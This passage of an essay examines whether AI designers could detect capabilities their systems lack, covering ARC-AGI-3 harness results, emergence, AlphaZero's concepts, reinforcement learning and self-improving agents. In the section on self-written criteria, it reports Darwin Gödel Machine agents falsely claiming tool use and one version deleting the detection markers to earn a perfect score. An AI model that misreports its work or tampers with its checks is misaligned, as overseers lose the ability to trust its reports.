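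To remedy this, Sloman, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, urges researchers to look beyond adult humans and study many kinds of minds and the requirements that each kind meets. One way is to look for large jumps in design during evolution and compare what animals could do before and after. This seems a good way to reveal neglected abilities, and Sloman's own examples show that an ability can stop being tacit once somebody analyses it. But a researcher who has never used an ability is unlikely to think of analysing it. According to luccogzest, in *What We Cut from Education*, Sloman worries that schools have largely stopped teaching students to construct geometric proofs, which he considers a key form of reasoning.

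#### Deutsch on creativity

David Deutsch thinks nobody has yet been able to describe creativity, which he defines in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" as the human ability to produce new explanations. A programmer who writes a temperature converter can say in advance what the correct outputs are, but nobody can do this for a program that is supposed to explain dark matter. If the programmer could list the acceptable explanations, none would be new, because the programmer would already have thought of them. The text on the Oxford Martin School website claims that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming a general AI than Turing would have been.

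The dark-matter example shows that one cannot specify creativity by listing its products. One may still be able to test for those products, because a good answer can be checked without being written into the test. A proof checker does this in mathematics, but physics has no equivalent for explanations, so experts have to judge whether an idea accounts for the facts better than its rivals.

A commenter on *Creative blocks*, an online discussion of the essay, replies that creativity must be some form of search, perhaps guided by experience with similar problems. Deutsch (2019) gives a reason to think that this leaves out the hard part. Writing about how our ancestors learned by imitation, he argues that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs, cannot produce a new guess about the purpose of an action. The rule for a hypothesis h and evidence e is

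$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

If nobody has thought of h, its starting probability P(h) is effectively zero, and no amount of evidence will raise it. The theoretical agent AIXI avoids this by starting with every computable hypothesis, which no real computer could do. The commenter may well be right that creativity is search, but a practical system would still need a way to choose which few of the countless possible hypotheses to consider, and nobody can yet explain how people do that. The lack of an explanation would matter less if a system could acquire creativity without a specification, as neural networks have acquired other abilities.

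### Abilities that a system has but does not show

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran the same model in two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness, used for every company's models, let Astra carry forward the notes it chose to keep. The other harness used context management that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed long histories to make room for more.

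| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is more than 35 points at every setting. With Astra's earlier reasoning preserved, effort made almost no difference to the score. Someone who had only the standard scores, which generally rose with effort, might have concluded that Astra needed to think harder.

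OpenAI had already misjudged an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in this way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move, so it had to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation.

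Elicitation means getting a system to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools or further training. Two settings were enough to do this for Sol. Sol could not have learned how to discover the rules of a game from either setting, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities it already had. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that an ability is missing.

The standard score still reflects a useful ability, which is keeping good notes. In the standard harness, the model must decide for itself what to write down, and ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. Astra seems to have been worse at keeping notes than at working out the games. A designer who took the score as a measure of Astra's skill at learning rules would have tried to improve that skill instead of its note-keeping.

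Changing the harness can also make a model seem to have gained a new ability. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage, like that of many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

If a system's score rises without any change to its weights, the system must have had the ability all along. Designers learn much less from a score that stays low, because they may not have found the right setting. Further training makes it harder to tell whether the ability was already there. If ten examples are enough to bring it out, the system probably had most of it already, but a million examples may have created it.

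### Abilities that no person has

People never missed ultraviolet vision because nobody had it. They first learned of ultraviolet light in 1801, from its effect on a chemical. In the 1880s the English naturalist John Lubbock found that ants could see it. When he shone a spectrum of light onto a nest, the ants carried their young away from the area just beyond the violet, which looked dark to him. The designers of an AI might have no equivalent of the chemical or the ants to show them what their system lacks.

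Test designers also tend to remove any task that might reveal the gap. ARC Prize keeps only games that people can solve. This makes sense for comparing AI with people, but it gives the benchmark the same limit as METR's time horizons. Even if designers kept a task that might reveal the gap, in many fields nobody would know the right answer.

When designers do see a failure, the familiar explanations are too little data, too little computing power or too little training. These have often been correct, and it can take a great deal of training to find out when they are not. Suppose a laboratory has a benchmark of 1,000 hard tasks. With enough training, the system might eventually solve them all, or 200 of them might require an ability that this kind of system will never gain from more training. The invented figures below show how many tasks the system would fail in each case.

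| Computing power used for training | More training would fix everything | 200 tasks need a missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 500 | 500 |
| 10 times | 397 | 397 |
| 100 times | 315 | 329 |
| 1,000,000 times | 126 | 224 |

After a hundredfold increase, the two hypotheses' predictions differ by only 14 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The designers would see steady progress either way, and they would be right to continue, because more training still helps. The lack of the ability would become obvious only after far more training.

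### What researchers think is missing

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that there were "some missing capabilities at the moment". The World Economic Forum transcript shows that he had in mind coming up with the question or hypothesis in the first place, which he called much harder than solving existing problems. He thought one or two ingredients might be missing. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports a longer list from another of his talks that week: learning from a few examples, learning continually, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

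Continual learning is the easiest of these to describe. A model's weights normally stay fixed once its designers release it, so a model that worked at a job for a year would end with the weights it started with. It can keep notes, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a better memory helps within a game. But it can write down only what it can put into words. Someone who woke up every morning unable to cycle would get little help from a diary of past lessons. If research also depends on tacit skill, as Polanyi believed, notes may be a poor substitute for changing the weights. It is uncertain how poor, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are much shorter than a year's work.

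Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, thinks that current systems lack a world model, an internal model for predicting the consequences of their actions. According to Kahn, he points out that AI can pass the bar exam but we still have no domestic robots. Astra's performance is evidence against the broadest version of this claim. In one maze game, with access to a code interpreter, it wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize accepts that Astra can build causal models of its games, but notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A kitchen is much messier, so LeCun may still be right about the physical world. The lack of domestic robots is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because they also need good, affordable hands.

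ARC Prize expected people to remain better than AI at learning from few examples. It thought that even an AI that solved a game would need many more actions than a person. But with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which is good evidence that it can learn a new game efficiently. It had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, however, so it may still need a great many examples to learn something unlike anything in that text. The failed prediction also shows how hard it is to guess which human advantages will last, even for people who study them full-time.

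Research judgement is probably the candidate with the best direct evidence. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research project, but their work did not satisfy the researchers whose questions they were studying. The hard part is telling which questions are worth asking before anyone knows the answers. Lenat's program AM posed plenty of questions in the 1970s, but many were useless. This judgement is hard to train because feedback may take years, so the weakness could come from a lack of practice rather than a limit of the system. This candidate matters most for self-improvement, because a system with poor research judgement would also be poor at working out what else it lacked.

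People can do all of these things. Hassabis defines general AI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, and anyone who uses that definition will look for gaps by comparing AI with people. Filling every gap on his list might give AI abilities of a higher kind than today's systems have, but it would not by itself produce intelligence of a higher kind than ours.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks ran into a related difficulty in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, which lists seven capabilities that AI lacked and warns that they get "fuzzier and fuzzier" as the list goes on. An ability only slightly beyond current systems is easier to describe. Even writers who look for neglected abilities look for human ones. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* credits Erik Larson's 2021 book with a theory of a kind of human intelligence "largely beyond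 the notice of researchers". Larson means abduction, or guessing an explanation for what one observes, which is close to what Deutsch calls creativity.

### Unified consciousness

The philosopher David Pearce proposes a missing element that he thinks a digital system could never discover. When you watch a red ball roll across a table, different groups of brain cells respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet you experience a single moving ball. Pearce calls this phenomenal binding. In outline, he argues as follows:

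1. Unified experience makes people more capable. Some people with brain damage can see only one object at a time, and they struggle with everyday tasks.
2. A digital computer consists of separate components, and no program can join them into a single experience.
3. So digital AI lacks something useful that people have.
4. Nobody can learn what experience is like without having any, so a digital AI could not find out what it was missing, however much it improved itself.

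The patients are weak evidence for the first premise. They have lost both the experience of a whole scene and the ability to keep track of several objects, so we can't tell whether the ability depended on the experience. A computer can keep track of an object's colour, shape and position by storing them in one record, and driving software follows many cars at once this way.

For the second premise, Pearce suggests that brains achieve binding through quantum states that extend across many neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, whereas a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Pearce accepts that the states would be very brief and thinks experiments could detect them, but none has.

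Others doubt that consciousness belongs on a list of requirements. Sloman considers the concept too confused to be a well-defined requirement for AI. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes Deutsch as saying that programmers could already make a computer self-aware in the behavioural sense, for example by having it use a mirror to work out facts about itself. He expects general AI to be capable of self-awareness because it is general. This doesn't answer Pearce, who is talking about experience and not behaviour, but he should still explain what a system without experience would be unable to do.

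If some task requires unified consciousness, people will do better at it than digital systems, and both the designers and the system could notice the difference. Otherwise, unified consciousness may matter for other reasons, but a system without it lacks no capability. One possible exception is describing experience from the inside, which a system without experience could only imitate. Pearce could reply that a digital system might notice its failures but never understand their cause. That is reasonable, but he would have to give up the claim that the system could not discover that anything was missing.

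### Whether failures can reveal a gap that nobody can name

Designers don't need to name an ability to suspect that it is missing. OpenAI's researchers became suspicious because Sol could finish a long video game but failed at simple puzzles. Doctors have learned about the brain from similar mixtures of success and failure. A woman with brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning could not say which way a slot was tilted, but when researchers asked her to post a card through it, she turned the card correctly. This showed that the brain uses sight in at least two separate ways, which nobody could have discovered by looking inward. Sloman recommends evidence from brain damage for this reason.

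The laboratory with 1,000 tasks could do something similar by looking at which tasks its systems fail. Suppose it trains five models on different data and each fails 200 tasks. If the failures were independent and every task were equally hard, we would expect fewer than one task that all five models fail. If they all fail the same 200, they share a weakness. Those tasks may simply be harder, in which case the models should gradually learn to solve them with more training. If they learn to solve nearly everything else but hardly any of these, the designers have good reason to suspect a missing ability, even if they can't see what the tasks have in common.

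This is a strong objection to the idea that designers could never detect a gap they can't describe, at least for abilities that people have, because a person can show that the task is possible. It is weaker for abilities that no person has. For example, nobody can predict the date of a large earthquake, and an AI's predictions would be easy to check. But if every AI failed, we would not know whether they lacked a concept, whether they needed measurements that nobody has taken, or whether the task was impossible. A single system that succeeded would settle the matter, much as Lubbock's ants showed that an animal could see ultraviolet light. This is a reason to build and test several different kinds of AI, since systems with the same design may all fail at the same tasks.

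Even a clear pattern of failure may lead people to look for the wrong thing. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and he again proposed an unknown planet. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but the missing piece was a new theory of gravity, which Einstein supplied in 1915.

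## Abilities that arose without being specified

A system can acquire an ability that nobody has named. If the selection criterion rewards what the ability makes possible, changes that move the system towards it will tend to score better and survive. Neither the system nor its designers need to know what those changes have in common. Evolution produced human intelligence this way, and AI training has since produced several abilities that no engineer specified.

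### Human evolution

Natural selection can produce a complex organ without any description of that organ to work from. Animals inherit small random changes, and the changes that help them leave more offspring become more common. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger worked out how a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could become an eye with a lens. They divided the path into 1,829 steps, each of which altered one measurement by 1% and made the image slightly sharper. Even on cautious assumptions, they estimated that the whole path would take fewer than 400,000 generations.

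The example depends on every step being useful. Suppose an ability needs two changes, each of which turns up once in a million births. If the first is useful by itself, it will eventually spread, and the second can then arise in animals that already have it. Tens of millions of births may be enough for both. If neither is useful without the other, they normally have to turn up together, which happens about once in a trillion births.

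We also don't know how likely human intelligence was to evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that any species able to wonder about its origins must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. This would be true of us even if intelligence had failed to evolve on a billion similar planets. Crows and octopuses, whose ancestors split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, also solve problems, so some of the steps towards intelligence are probably not rare. However, only one lineage developed science. Human evolution therefore shows that blind selection can produce a higher kind of intelligence, but not that it usually does.

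### Learning from examples in the prompt

An early case in AI was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word fragment. Yet if a prompt listed a few English words with their French translations and ended with another English word, GPT-3 would often supply the French. It picked up the task from the prompt, without any change to its weights.

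Training a model to predict text favours this ability indirectly, because text is full of patterns that begin partway through a document. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described part of the mechanism. If a story mentions "Mrs Okonkwo" once and "Mrs" appears again, certain components of the network use the word that followed the first "Mrs" to make "Okonkwo" more likely. These components formed during a short stretch of training, when the model also became much better at using earlier text.

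OpenAI's researchers had some reason to expect the ability, because an earlier model had shown hints of it. They wanted to know whether a larger model would be better at it, and they didn't have to work out how to build the ability themselves.

#### The dispute over emergence

After seeing some examples, GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

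Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. An answer to an addition problem counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole n-digit answer right with probability pⁿ.

| Each digit | Five-digit answer | Ten-digit answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
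| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% |

The steady rise in the left-hand column looks sudden in the right-hand column. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported cases in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both of which make gradual improvement look sudden.

The exchange settled that a jump on a graph is not enough to show that a new kind of ability has appeared, but left open whether some abilities do arrive abruptly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on several benchmarks stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. For designers who cannot name what their system lacks, how abruptly an ability arrives matters less than the fact that training a model to predict text taught it arithmetic at all.

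### Chess concepts that AlphaZero found

AlphaZero's selection criterion was the result of the game. The program never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its network came to represent many of the concepts that human players use, none of which it had at the start.

AlphaZero might also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

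They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since the stronger version had presumably learned something that the weaker one had not. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. The network represents every position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues searched for a pattern of weights, v, that used as few of these numbers as possible and satisfied

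$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each move t, where the plus sign marks the chosen continuation and the minus sign a rejected one. Such a pattern is a candidate for whatever made the chosen plan better. The search needs no name for it.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check that a concept was new, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

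Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
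| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The published gain for the fourth player is 6 percentage points, which doesn't match these counts. An earlier version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives 38% and 44%, and the second figure would fit 7 of 16.) Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

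The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. Some of the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to look for stranger moves, rather than learning the particular concepts.

The concepts seem to be new knowledge of a known kind. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to lure a pawn forward, retreats, and later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight because the pawn's advance has exposed the enemy king. Strong players know about luring pawns and sacrificing queens, but they would not have combined the two in that position. If a grandmaster can learn the idea from a few examples, it is not a higher kind of ability than grandmasters already have.

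The study could hardly have reached any other conclusion, though, because it kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples and counted a success only when a person learned one too. If AlphaZero has a concept that no person could grasp, the filters may have removed it, or it may be one of the five on which nobody improved.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

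AlphaZero started from random moves, so its training must have created its skill. A language model starts reinforcement learning with what it learned in pretraining, and researchers disagree about whether the further training adds new abilities or only elicits existing ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after reinforcement learning. The model before this training is the base model. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

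$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. A model that rarely succeeds on a single try may therefore already be able to produce the solution.

Training can also raise a model's score on single attempts while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. If each model had 256 attempts at each problem and needed only one success, the base model would average about 96% and the trained model 50%.

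Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using models of up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models solved. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did widen the range of problems a model could solve, but the new abilities came from the stronger model.

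Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late successes, but probably not most of them. One common benchmark, the AIME, is a competition for American school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked on an easier benchmark, and to five of the six they checked on the AIME.

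#### What the training changes

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the newest work, supports Yue and colleagues. It tested a model of four billion weights on 120 AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the rates were nearly the same, at 61.6% before training and 61.4% after.

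They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next word fragments differed. The models differed about 4% of the time, and the substitutions recovered roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered about a third by itself.

The trained model also writes "Wait" much more often, typically before it checks its work. But when Zhang, Lu and colleagues inserted the word by a fixed rule, the base model's success rate fell from 10% to under 5%, so checking helps only at the right moments. One possibility they raise is that the training improved the model's ability to detect when its reasoning had gone wrong.

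Rulin Shao and colleagues found even stronger evidence of elicitation in 2025. They rewarded one model's answers at random, and its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by about 21 points. Rewarding correct answers added about 29. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that ability must already have been in the model. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

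#### Evidence on the other side

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual, on logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and programming. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, however, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning, in this case with a curriculum, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

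The length and order of training could well make this difference, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. In their comparison of training methods, Yue and colleagues had the model make eight attempts at each problem. If its success rate is one in a million, about one set of eight attempts in 125,000 will contain a success, and the model can learn nothing from the others. If practice on easier problems first raises the rate to 1%, about one set in thirteen will contain a success. AlphaZero never had this difficulty because it played against itself, so one side could win however badly both played.

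The test cannot distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one. If a model fails 256 times in a row, we can be fairly sure its success rate is below about 1.2%, but not that it is zero. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 256 about 97% of the time. Language models normally give every possible text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues accept that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even typing at random would produce a correct solution.

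It makes more sense to use the working test for a higher kind of ability, which is whether a practical number of attempts would be enough. By that test, most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured are differences of degree, because 256 attempts and an answer checker are easy to provide.

But a model that becomes more reliable on small steps can improve much more on long tasks. Suppose that a proof needs ten insights in a row, and the base model has a 1% chance of each. It will complete the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is far more than any laboratory could run. If training on separate exercises raises each chance to 90%, the model will complete the proof about a third of the time. The base model could already reach each insight, but in practice it could not have produced the proof without further training. Reinforcement learning might therefore create an ability by eliciting the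 smaller abilities it depends on.

Both sides have mostly experimented on small models with little training by the standards of the large AI companies. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would overcome the limit they found.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine changes the harness around them. Each round goes like this:

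1. The machine picks a version of its agent from an archive. It favours versions with high scores and few descendants.
2. It looks at tasks on which that version failed and proposes an improvement, which the version then makes to its own code.
3. If the new version can still edit code, the machine runs it on a benchmark and adds it to the archive.

An agent can rewrite its harness, meaning its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works, but not the model's weights, the benchmark or the rule for picking versions. Over 80 rounds, the score on one set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. On another set, it rose from 14% to 31%. The improved harnesses also helped other models, so the changes were not just tricks suited to one model.

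On the first benchmark, this roughly matched the best openly available harnesses that people had designed. A few months later, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored 77% with only two simple tools, much like those the Darwin Gödel Machine had started with. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the machine used only 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Still, the difference suggests a limit to how much a better harness can improve a fixed model's performance.

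The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, changes how the search chooses which version to build on. Its designers found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. For example, a version that scores 35% may lead to others that score 50%, while one that scores 40% leads to no improvement. The machine therefore judges each version by the results of all its descendants. Its best agent matched leading human-designed ones on a related benchmark. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, though outside tests still supply the scores.

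Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar search to improve algorithms, and some of its discoveries have been used to build AI. One of them shortened the training of Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself uses, by 1%. But ten such savings in a row would cut training time by less than 10%.

### When the system writes its own criterion

In all these cases, the selection criterion came from outside the system, meaning that the system could not raise its score just by changing the criterion. Survival depended on the environment, prediction error depended on text that people had written, and AlphaZero's results depended on the rules of chess. Even the random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiment came from outside, although they could only bring out abilities the model already had.

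In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they had not. The researchers set the machine to fix this, using markers in the agents' records to detect false claims. One version of the agent removed the markers, so the detector found no false claims and gave it a perfect score.

An outside criterion can also reward less than its designers intended. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding a model only for its final answer does not ensure that its written reasoning leads to that answer or lets anyone verify it. Designers who wanted good reasoning would have to reward it separately, which requires some idea of what good reasoning is.

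A system can take over part of the job with little danger of this kind. In some forms of self-play, a model invents programming problems and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model chooses what to practise but doesn't judge its own answers. It can still leave an ability unpractised if it never invents a problem that needs it.

Training a model on answers it has marked itself is riskier, especially on problems it can rarely solve, which are the ones where it would need a new ability. Suppose the model accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On easy problems, where 90% of its answers are correct, fewer than 1% of the answers it accepts are wrong. On hard problems, where 1% are correct, about 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it then trains on the answers it accepted for hard problems, it will mostly learn to produce wrong answers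 that pass its own check.

Chen and colleagues report that models which reward themselves learn to exploit their own judgement. They also describe a study in which models revised drafts of literary translations. The revisions made the drafts more fluent and more like the revising model's own writing, but did much less to correct errors of meaning. Nearly all the work they survey keeps a fixed outside standard, so there is little direct evidence about systems that rewrite their own standards.

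A system needs some standard for comparing a new criterion with the old one before it can prefer the new one. If the standard is its own present judgement, a gap in that judgement may carry over into the new criterion. Ding and Wang argue in *Grounded Scaling* (2026) that a system needs evidence from beyond human text to tell whether a candidate concept corresponds to anything real. They work for Alibaba and recommend commercial platforms as a source of such evidence, which is a reason for some caution. Their general point doesn't depend on that recommendation, though it applies less to mathematics, where a proof checker can verify results without contact with the physical world.

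An AI might develop its own criteria through a process like natural selection. Pain and curiosity are standards inside an animal that guide what it learns from hour to hour, and natural selection kept the versions that helped animals survive. An AI could invent many tests, train copies of itself on each, and keep the tests whose copies did better at something it could not rig, such as predicting the results of new experiments. This would be slow and take a lot of computation, and it would miss any ability that made no difference to the predictions.

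Designers might also be unable to tell whether a system had lowered its standards or written a good test for an ability nobody else had. In both cases, they would see a high score on a test whose purpose they did not understand. They could tell the difference only if the new ability let the system do something else that they knew how to check.

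## What follows if one missing capability holds back the rest

A single missing ability can hold back a whole research project. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only until the remaining part takes up most of the time. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

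$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose that AI does 90% of a laboratory's research work 100 times faster than people did, and the other 10% goes at the old pace. A project that used to take 1,000 days now takes 109, 9 for AI's part and 100 for the rest, so it is about 9 times faster. If AI then learns to do the last 10% 100 times faster as well, the project takes 10 days and is 100 times faster than at the start.

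The last ability covers only a tenth of the original work, but gaining it would make the project about eleven times faster. Further progress in what AI already does well would barely shorten the project. If AI did its nine-tenths of the work 1,000 times faster than people instead of 100 times, the project would still take about 101 days.

The example assumes that every project needs both parts, that the parts cannot overlap, and that AI's work is as good as the work it replaces. It also leaves out the wait for training runs, which would make a hundredfold gain unrealistic. The most doubtful assumption is that nobody can replace the slow part with more of the fast part. If the slow part is choosing which experiments to run, a laboratory whose experiments took almost no time could run far more of them and spend less time choosing.

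The formula also requires that somebody can already do the last 10%. If a project needs an ability that no person or AI has, it never finishes, however fast the rest becomes. Only such an ability could be a higher kind of intelligence than ours. But an ability that people have and AI lacks could still matter a great deal, because a laboratory whose AI gained it could search through many more possible designs for a mind.

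### The argument for a single missing ingredient

Yudkowsky has long argued that a few deep insights might account for most of the difference between weak and strong general intelligence. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. Calculus, for example, gives mathematicians one method for finding the area under a great many curves, where they would otherwise need a new trick for each. An AI that lacked a comparable insight about thinking might be clumsy at many tasks and improve at all of them together once it gained the insight.

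The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a recent version of this view. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden rise to superintelligence.) He thinks that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which evolution did not adapt to any of these tasks.
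2. The design must be fairly simple, because the instructions for it fit into our genome. Much of the work is done by the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learning system.
3. Nobody yet knows how the cortex learns.
4. So a simple and very general way of learning remains to be discovered, and an AI that used it would need little further work.

Robots illustrate the last step. Byrnes thinks that the right kind of AI could learn to control a new kind of robot by practising for a few hours, as a person does when learning to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control. He expects that no research project will be needed first, whereas an economist might expect people to do one, and many AI researchers expect AI to do it for them.

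He guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, he says, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. He also thinks that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. If these estimates are right, a small team of people could do the remaining work without recursive self-improvement (RSI).

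An idea can take a long time to find, even if it looks simple afterwards. In reply to the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method, Byrnes notes that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize.

This is a good answer to the objection, but the fourth step remains weak. The brain shows that a general way of learning exists, and the genome suggests that its description is short. Neither shows that the method will work well soon after its discovery. The basic design of a language model also fits into a few pages, yet laboratories spent years making it useful. The argument also relies on the comparison with chimpanzees, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines and treats as only slight evidence for a very fast rise.

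### Many pieces, or a worse version first

Hanson argued in 2008 that ability comes mostly from accumulating many pieces, such as facts, skills and methods. He found support in Lenat's program EURISKO. Lenat had concluded that his programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project in which people wrote common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Hanson thought Lenat had drawn the right lesson.

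Later developments partly support both sides. Cyc never became a general AI, and the systems that overtook it use a single training procedure that can be described briefly, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But that procedure needs an enormous amount of text, full of the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson had in mind. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Hanson also expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely, and that Christiano has since become the main defender of gradual progress.

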